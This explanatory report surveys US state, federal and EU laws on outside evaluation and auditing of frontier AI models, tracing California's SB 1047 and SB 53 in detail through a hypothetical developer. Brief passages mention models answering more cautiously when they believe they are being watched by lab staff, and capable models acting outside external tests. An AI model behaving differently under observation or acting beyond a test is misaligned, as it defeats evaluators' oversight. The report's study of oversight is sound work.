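# Laws on External and Third-Party Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

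## What outside evaluation and auditing of AI models mean

In outside evaluation and auditing, people who do not work for an AI company examine its models or the company itself. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run most of the safety tests on their own products. Since 2024, lawmakers in Congress and several US states, along with the European Union, have produced laws, codes and bills that require or encourage outside checks. Some call for tests of a model, some call for a review of whether the company kept its promises, and some only determine who may sell audits.

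The terms for outside review of AI models vary in meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the general term, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or an organization. An audit, as the paper defines it, combines verification and evaluation and relies on deep access to non-public information. Statutes can use "audit" more narrowly. The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a check of compliance, which an auditor could probably complete without testing a model. In this report, an external model evaluation is testing of a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards by people who do not work for its developer. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a company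 did what a law or its own published framework requires.

### Three checks on one developer

Alder, a hypothetical developer, is about to release a new model. It has published a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for instance by giving expert help with a biological weapon. Alder promises to test each new model for that kind of help. If the score passes a set threshold, Alder will add a filter that blocks such requests, and its head of safety must sign off before release. Alder also promises to keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to run the model, on servers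 that few employees can access.

In an external model evaluation, outsiders may test the model directly. Virologists might give it laboratory problems with its safety filter on and then off, while other testers try to talk it past the filter. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also counts rerunning the company's own tests and reviewing whether those tests measure the right thing. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, outsiders reviewed the methods. OpenAI had deliberately retrained the model to be dangerous, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the retraining, so the reviewers criticized the procedure, and OpenAI changed parts of it.

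A clean result from the evaluators would leave many questions unanswered. They may have lacked the skill or time to find a weakness, and the Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may surface only after release. The model may also act differently during testing. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who was supposedly asking. The effects were small on average, but models that took the user for an AI lab employee tended to answer more cautiously. The evaluators would also have no reason to learn that Alder's head of safety never signed anything, or that Alder's staff use an unfiltered version every day.

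A compliance auditor would look for those lapses by reading test records, comparing dates and interviewing staff. The auditor might discover that the biological test took place three weeks after release, but would not ask whether Alder drew its line in a sensible place. If the line is so high that no model could ever cross it, Alder still passes. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, would keep the risk down. A law that mandates only compliance reviews lets the company choose the standard it is judged against.

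The security review examines Alder's servers. Reviewers can compare Alder's controls with a standard such as ISO 27001, for which Anthropic holds an outside certificate, or Alder can hire penetration testers, who attack its systems with permission. Brundage and colleagues think security often needs the second approach, since a real attacker combines small weaknesses that a checklist treats separately. Alder could do very well in this review and still sell a model that gives customers dangerous advice. The checks overlap a little because Alder's framework contains a promise about its servers. A compliance auditor would ask whether Alder kept that promise, though perhaps without trying to break in.

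### Invited, required or uninvited

Most outside testing with privileged access happens because the developer asked for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out typical terms. Evaluators may get early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. They sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and the payment never depends on the results. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy, and its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An evaluator that finds a problem with an unreleased model therefore needs the developer's written consent to publish it. Such work can still be thorough. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave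 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. But the developer chooses whom to invite, and Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get no more access than ordinary users.

In a newer version, the invited outsiders work in the company's offices. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that this work had begun and proposed making it a principle of legislation. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators who work and socialize with the staff will find it hard to criticize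 them.

Political pressure can lead companies to invite auditors even when no statute requires it. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls (a company's procedures for making sure it follows its own rules), audits and board oversight. The companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

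An audit required by statute can resemble a voluntary one, since the company can still choose and pay the auditor, but the company cannot decline it. The statute can also specify what the auditor must see and what the report must contain, and a regulator can act if the company withholds information. Illinois is the first state to require such an audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

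The third kind of outsider is a researcher who opens an ordinary account, probes the model and publishes the results without asking permission. This researcher has more freedom than any contract would allow, but sees only the public product and may break the company's terms of use by probing it. The company might then close the account or threaten a lawsuit. The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a rule or promise that shields people from legal action if they meet stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, but only for people who follow established practice, so that no one can use the protection to escape liability for real harm.

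### Why outsiders are wanted, and why developers hold back

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* raises the basic complaint that companies write and grade their own tests. A developer that wants to release its model also has to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this can put on safety teams to narrow a test or approve a launch early. They also offer some evidence that outside testing helps. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed.

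Outside evaluation has benefits besides reducing conflicts of interest. A software company may employ few virologists or people who have run real cyberattacks, and the Frontier Model Forum itself names specialist knowledge as a reason to bring in outsiders. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may also tell an outside reviewer about problems they kept from their managers.

Much of the evidence that would show a model is safe is confidential, sometimes for good reason, so publishing more cannot settle every doubt about a developer's claims. An auditor can read the private material and give the public a conclusion. That conclusion also matters to rival companies. Homewood and colleagues observe that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so one company's unchecked claim is a problem for the others.

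Outside testing can still be unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains hard to build evaluations that measure what the assessor intends, and that there is little agreement among experts on which risks matter most.

Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Training methods are trade secrets, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a security compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Attackers also target evaluators. METR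 disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models. Another risk is that a capable model may act outside the test. After incidents in external test environments, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

The Forum proposes providing only the minimum information an assessment needs. Homewood and colleagues suggest tools that other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms, background checks and logs of every file a reviewer opens. These seem workable for documents. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the debate should be about access to people instead, because an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none.

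A company with the power to redact could use it to protect a password or to hide an embarrassing paragraph. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Edwards still expects such decisions to be political and commercial, and an outside reader would have trouble telling why something had been redacted.

### What a law has to settle

Anyone drafting a rule on outside assessment has to answer the same questions, whether the rule concerns tests or audits.

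1. Who is covered? The drafter needs a line that separates the companies with duties from everyone else.
2. What is assessed? The object might be a model, the company's compliance, its security, or the adequacy of its framework.
3. Who qualifies to do it? Krywko found no standard for a rigorous audit, which makes competence hard to certify. Chiodo would want the audit team to mirror the development team role for role.
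4. What counts as independent? The developer usually pays. A law can forbid payment that depends on the result, or shared financial interests, or a quick move from the auditor's staff to the developer's.
5. What access is given? The range runs from an ordinary user account to internal records, staff interviews and the weights themselves.
6. Who sees the report? It could stay with the board, go to a regulator or reach the public, and someone has to decide on redactions.
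7. Who is liable? A developer might mislead its auditor, an auditor might sign a careless report, and an uninvited researcher might face a lawsuit for finding a real flaw.

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois counts both integer and floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps, and includes those used for later fine-tuning. Performing 10^26 operations would take almost four months on 10,000 processors that each perform 10^15 a second. A large frontier developer is a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, including the Illinois audit.

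Computing power is a useful threshold because a company can calculate it before anyone tests the model. But it is only a proxy for danger, and a developer that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model that falls below the threshold. Brundage and colleagues would instead define the frontier by capability, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best.

### The measures by date

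- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill with an annual audit requirement.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that includes a role for external evaluators. It concerns systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.
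- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act. A later bill in the state deals with third-party verifiers.
- 2026: Virginia enacts HB 797, which orders a study of how to license independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government designates or licenses as fit to assess AI systems. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects a licensing bill in early 2027.
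- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs the annual audit mandate, which takes effect in 2028.
- September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).
- September 2026: OpenAI endorses the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits, the subject of CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.
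- December 2026: California's ASSURE Act, a bill, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers, as Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports.

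## California's SB 1047 and its vetoed annual audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the developer of a very large AI model to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, but some of the wording of its audit clause reappears in the later Illinois audit requirement.

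### Which developers needed an auditor

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably estimated by the developer. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

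The later state laws kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the cost of the model with the revenue of the company. SB 1047 would therefore have covered a well-funded start-up with no revenue. Because a model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds, cheaper computing would have reduced the number of models the bill covered over time. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

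### What the auditor had to check

The audit covered compliance with the entire section of the bill on the developer's safety duties. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, roughly what later laws call a frontier AI framework. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

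These duties made the audit broader than the compliance check that Alder, the hypothetical developer, could pass by setting an unreachable danger threshold. Under SB 1047, the protocol had to contain protections that would, if they worked, satisfy a duty to take reasonable care. An auditor would probably have had to consider whether Alder's threshold was sensible before signing off on that. The bill also allowed courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers when judging reasonable care, and an auditor might have done the same. Still, the text refers only to compliance, so a cautious auditor could have read the job narrowly.

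The bill would have required a company's safety protocol to be objective and specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it, so a vague promise would itself have been a violation.

### Standards, access and the report

The bill would have required auditors to follow "best practices for auditors" and binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. Those rules had to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits, and be consistent with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. But the agency's deadline was January 1, 2027, a year after the audit duty would have begun, so auditors might have had only best practices to follow in the first round. Krywko later found that no standard exists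 for a rigorous AI audit, which suggests that those practices would have been little help.

The California Legislature also left it to the agency to define auditor independence. The audit clause required an "independent audit" by a "third-party auditor" but defined neither term, and it did not forbid an auditor from owning shares in the developer or selling it other services. The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid for the audit.

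The bill entitled the auditor to "unredacted materials as necessary" for the work, which most naturally means documents. The clause did not mention staff interviews, the model's weights or any chance to test the model. An auditor who doubted Alder's biological test would have had detailed notes on how to repeat it, but no clear right to use the model to do so.

The report had to assess in detail what the developer had done to comply, identify any violations and recommend improvements. It also had to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to do their jobs. Alder's missing sign-off from its head of safety would probably have appeared in this part of the report. The lead auditor had to sign the report to certify the results.

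The bill would have required the developer to keep the full report for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy prominently and send the same version to the state's Attorney General. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could request the full report to check whether the redactions were justified, but the public could not obtain it from the Attorney General through a records request. The clause set no deadline for publication, and the developer had no duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

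### What auditors risked

The bill barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for violations of the audit clause, but the penalty provision mistakenly singled out paragraph 6, which covers the developer's duty to publish, instead of paragraph 7, which contains the rule on misrepresentation. A dishonest auditor probably could still have been penalized, because the provision also applied to any auditor who violated the rest of the clause intentionally or with reckless disregard. An auditor who was merely careless faced no civil penalty.

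The penalty amounts are also unclear. The bill capped penalties at $100,000 for a repeat violation and $10 million in total for related ones, but its $50,000 cap on a first violation refers to a different section, on the operators of large computing clusters. The audit clause contains a similar mistake, citing the agency's power to update the computing thresholds instead of its power to regulate audits.

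Under SB 1047, an auditor who lied could have been fined even if nobody was hurt, but a developer would have faced civil penalties only if its violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. A developer that never hired an auditor would probably have paid no penalty, though the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the audit.

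The audit clause did not protect auditors from lawsuits. The bill's whistleblower rules might have helped some of them, since they defined "employee" to include contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed the risk of critical harm. The rules would have barred developers from preventing these people from taking evidence of a violation to the Attorney General, or retaliating against them for doing so.

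### How the clause entered the bill

The bill originally did not include this audit. Under the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in spring 2024, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual self-certifications. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

Amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) added outside audits to the bill in June. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a covered model, and only an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division could have issued one. This requirement was much stronger than the one in the final bill, because the auditor could have held up a release and the state would have decided who was qualified to audit.

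Neither feature survived. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division in the pre-August version gave auditors only non-binding guidance, so the accreditation plan had apparently been dropped by then. The August amendments abolished the division in response to worries about bureaucracy and gave its auditing work to the Government Operations Agency, which could now issue binding rules. They also added the penalties for auditors who misrepresent their findings. Developers would now publish redacted audit reports instead of submitting full ones to the division, and Calvin expected the auditors to help ensure that companies did not redact too much.

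The final version of the bill required the audit two years earlier than the June plan did, but no longer required it before a model's release. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the audit clause did not change between August 22 and final passage.

### What people said about the audit

Most of the public debate over SB 1047 was about things other than the audit. At the June hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener argued that the state should not simply trust companies to run the safety tests they had promised, because nobody knew who would lead them in five years or what profit pressure they would face. He was defending the bill as a whole, though this is also a good argument for an audit. The sponsors' two witnesses did not mention auditing in their opening testimony either.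 METR sent its policy director to answer technical questions.

The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed the bill. Its witness criticized the thresholds, developers' liability for other people's misuse, and the shutdown requirement, but not the audit. This is weak evidence of the Chamber's view of the audit, which had only just been added to the bill, and the Chamber was still reading the amendments. But opponents raised similar objections in August. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those who objected to the thresholds and liability rules. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, worried about how anyone could shut down a model that others had already downloaded.

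Anthropic made the most specific criticism of the audit, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a letter to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company had opposed letting the state dictate safety practices before any harm occurred, and the August amendments had removed most of that power. Amodei thought the audit might restore some of it. The Government Operations Agency would write non-binding guidance for developers and binding rules for their auditors. If the rules required auditors to check whether a company followed the guidance, the guidance would become compulsory in practice.

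Amodei did not expect this to happen but found the wording ambiguous. Amodei wrote that the arrangement could produce clear standards and "a well-functioning audit ecosystem" if done well, but could draw audits away from the core safety questions if done badly. The concern about the drafting seems reasonable to me, since the bill required the agency to protect the quality of audits but put few limits on what it could have auditors examine.

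### The veto

Newsom did not give audits as a reason for the veto. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention audits or auditors, even in its summary of the bill.

Newsom objected mainly to the thresholds. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's provision for updating the thresholds would have only partly addressed this. The agency could have lowered the threshold for computing operations, but a cheap model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was.

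Newsom also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" without considering how people use a model, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The audit was presumably one of those standards. If so, he objected to which companies would be audited, and a bill with a different scope could have kept the clause. Finally, he complained that the bill was not based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

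Newsom agreed with much of what Wiener wanted. In his veto message, he called for safety protocols and for clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he accepted that California might need to act without Congress. This does not show that he supported audits, since he could have disliked that provision without listing it among his objections. In a statement released by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and added that the industry's voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

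### The working group's advice

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a scientific analysis of frontier models and their risks (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments, and finished in June.

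The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any bill. It favors a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers explain their own technology, since they know it best, and someone else checks their claims. It argues that company disclosure is not enough because a company can only disclose what it knows, and developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. Outside evaluation could add thousands of testers with a wider range of backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer.

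Bommasani and colleagues distinguish third-party evaluators from "second-party contractors", whom the developer hires, and they value freedom from contractual ties as well as commercial ones. The auditor that a developer would have hired each year under SB 1047 looks closer to a second-party contractor, although the bill called it a "third-party auditor".

Their most concrete proposals therefore concern researchers who test models without the developer's invitation. They recommend a safe harbor for evaluators, similar to the protection available to people who look for security flaws in software. More than 350 researchers and advocates had requested such a safe harbor in an open letter in March 2024. They also want rules on how much warning a developer should get before a researcher publishes a flaw, and a system for passing findings to everyone affected. Telling a single company may not be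 enough, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

The report recommends that the public learn how much time and access external testers had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to disclose their findings. These modest disclosures would let readers tell a serious evaluation from a quick look under a restrictive contract.

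Bommasani and colleagues also give some support to formal auditing. They suggest that a certified auditor could receive information too sensitive to publish, and that companies with verified safety practices might face less legal risk and start to compete on safety. They do not recommend that California require an annual audit, or say who should certify the auditors or what an audit should contain. They ask lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit the purpose of each rule and to replace the metric behind a threshold if it stops working, which addresses Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

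The evidence for this advice is mostly indirect. The authors cite oil companies that understood the risks of climate change better than the public did, and argue that outside assessment could have given policymakers fuller evidence. This is plausible but hypothetical, and they caution against assuming that AI companies have the same motives. They had no record of mandatory frontier AI audits to study. Even if Newsom had signed SB 1047, it could not have provided one in time, because its audit requirement would not have begun until 2026.

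Legislators could use the report to argue for either compulsory audits or disclosure with better protection for researchers. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

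## California's SB 53: from an audit clause to a disclosure duty

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in California a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. One Assembly committee added an annual audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, and another removed it about six weeks later, in August. The law that Newsom signed on September 29 requires the largest developers to publish whether and how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require any outside review.

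### The July audit clause

The bill had no audit requirement when Senator Scott Wiener expanded it. His July 9 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes duties to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement. Wiener agreed to it, and the committee approved the amended bill with no votes against, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

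The reasoning appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the July 16 hearing. Staff compared a developer that assesses itself to a student grading their own exam. They also noted that the governor's working group had favored outside assessment and that New York's legislature had just passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act.

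The main difficulty was that hardly anyone could do the audits. Commenters on the working group's draft had described a young field with no agreed evaluation standards and poor access to the models. The committee reasoned that if the state guaranteed future demand for auditors, a market would grow to meet it. The audit duty would therefore start on January 1, 2030, leaving about four years to prepare.

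From then on, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, plus any other materials the auditor reasonably needed. The clause required the audit team to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in AI safety, which SB 1047 did not. It did not define independence, and neither did SB 1047.

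This was a narrow compliance audit. An auditor would probably have caught the late biological test and missing sign-off at Alder, the hypothetical developer, but would have accepted its unreachable danger threshold. The committee's staff wrote that auditors should also be able to judge whether a developer's methods suited the risks, but they did not add this to the clause.

The public would have learned little from these audits. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days of finishing. The bill exempted those summaries from public records requests, and the Attorney General would have published only anonymized, aggregated information from them once a year. SB 1047, by contrast, would have made each developer post a redacted copy of the report.

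The penalties were also small. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented a material fact could be fined up to $10,000, and a developer that deliberately skipped the audit, without endangering anyone, could be fined up to $100,000. The bill at that stage covered companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, so the developer's fine would have been less than 0.1% of a year's revenue, and possibly less than the price of the audit.

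### How the clause came out

On August 29, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state, struck the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) records both changes without giving a reason. It marks several of Wiener's other bills, but not SB 53, as passing "with author's amendments," which suggests that the changes were not Wiener's idea. Cost to the state seems an unlikely motive, since developers would presumably have paid the auditors and the Attorney General would have handled only a few summaries a year.

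The closest thing to an official explanation came two weeks later, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a second hearing on September 11. It lists the removal of the audit clause first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify who had raised concerns about audits. At that point, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The California Chamber's long July letter to the committee responded to a version of the bill that had no audit clause.

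Press reports point to industry lobbying in general. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published the week after the audit was removed from the bill, describes companies complaining, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. An annual audit could easily have prompted the first two complaints. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the law's weakening to tech industry lobbying. Transformer describes only one company request in detail, and it was not about the audit. On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

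Newsom's office may also have played a part in removing the audit clause. At the September hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, Wiener said he had worked intensively with the administration and others on the latest amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, described negotiations with the governor's staff. But both were describing changes made on the Assembly floor after the clause had been removed, and neither mentioned audits. The evidence indicates that legislators dropped the clause to reduce opposition, but does not show whose opposition mattered.

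The narrower bill then passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What developers must publish about outside evaluators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions outside assessment in two places. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The fifth is "Using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and how well its safeguards work. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved."

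The framework sets out a general policy, and the report covers what happened with one model. A developer can include the report in a system card, the technical document companies already publish with a new model. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a simpler report, with items such as the release date and supported languages, and need not mention outside evaluators.

The act defines neither "third parties" nor "third-party evaluators". A university laboratory with no ties to the developer presumably counts, and a consulting firm that gets most of its income from the developer might too. Under the act, giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share an unreleased model with testers without first publishing a transparency report.

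The July version of the bill would have told readers much more, as the comparison below shows.

| Subject | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Description of how the developer uses outsiders | Extent and method, "in specific detail" | General approach |
| Testers' access before release | Developer states how much and for how long | No duty to disclose |
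| Testers' independence | Developer states whether they were independent | No duty to disclose |
| Limits on the tests, or on what testers may reveal | Developer describes them | No duty to disclose |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and evaluation firms | Included | Removed |

The audit would not have begun until 2030, but the bill set no such delay for the other items in the table. The missing details about access and gag clauses therefore matter more than the missing audit to anyone reading a system card in 2026. Those details were also close to the disclosures that the governor's working group had recommended.

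The California Chamber's July letter had asked for roughly the wording that became law. The Chamber wanted developers to give only a high-level summary of their evaluations and of "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any". It argued that detailed disclosures could help attackers, just as a bank would help robbers by posting its camera positions and guard routines. That is a fair argument about the security of model weights, which the Chamber was discussing, but a much weaker one for withholding the name of an evaluation firm or the number of weeks it had with a model.

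### What a developer with no outside evaluators would write

Suppose Alder tests its new model entirely with its own staff. It could probably satisfy the act by stating in its framework that it does not use third parties to assess catastrophic risk or the effectiveness of its safeguards, and in its transparency report that no third-party evaluators were involved.

Legislative staff read the bill as requiring developers to disclose whether they use third parties, not as requiring them to use any. The September committee analysis says that a framework must disclose "whether" third parties take part in assessments, and that the bill prescribes no particular standards. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, describes the transparency report as covering whether the developer used third parties, and the Legislature's analysis of a later draft does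 the same. The word "extent" also allows for no third-party involvement. Someone could still argue that the act requires developers to use third parties, because it asks how they approach "using" them, and a company can hardly explain how it does something it does not do. The same list also includes securing model weights and responding to safety incidents, which nobody would regard as optional.

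Alder could not leave the subject out, because a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

If Alder's framework promises that independent virologists will test every new model, however, that promise becomes a legal duty, because the act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If Alder then skips the testing, its transparency report would either reveal the breach or add a false statement to it. This is probably the most useful effect of having both provisions.

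But it also gives Alder a reason to promise less. Alder could write that it "may consult external experts where appropriate", which commits it to almost nothing. It could also rewrite a firm promise before an awkward release, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 would have required protocols specific enough for an outsider to check, and the July version of SB 53 would have required an auditor to point out vague passages. The enacted law has no equivalent of either requirement.

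### False and misleading statements

The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they have followed their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

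If Alder wrote that independent experts had tested its model when none had, it would almost certainly break the first rule. Exaggeration is harder to judge. Alder might describe "extensive external testing" after one contractor had spent an afternoon with the model. The Attorney General would need to show that the phrase was misleading in a way that mattered, and Alder would reply that it sincerely considered an afternoon extensive. Since the act sets no scale for the extent of outside involvement, a court would have no obvious standard to apply.

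Large developers must summarize the results of the risk assessments they conduct under their frameworks. If an outside test was part of that process, a report that mentioned the tester but left out a serious finding would probably be incomplete as well as misleading. If Alder had arranged the test outside its framework, the duty to summarize results might not apply, and the Attorney General would have to rely on the general ban. Alder may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years.

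SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its section on civil penalties names only large ones. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue could therefore break the rule without facing a fine under the act.

SB 53 imposes no duties on evaluators. An evaluator that wrote a careless or dishonest report would face no penalty under the act, though the developer might break the law by repeating claims it knew to be false.

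### Whistleblower protection stops at the company's own staff

The Attorney General can act on a false statement only after someone notices it, and an outside evaluator would be well placed to notice. For example, if Alder's system card described six weeks of testing when the testers had only three days, the testers would know the description was false.

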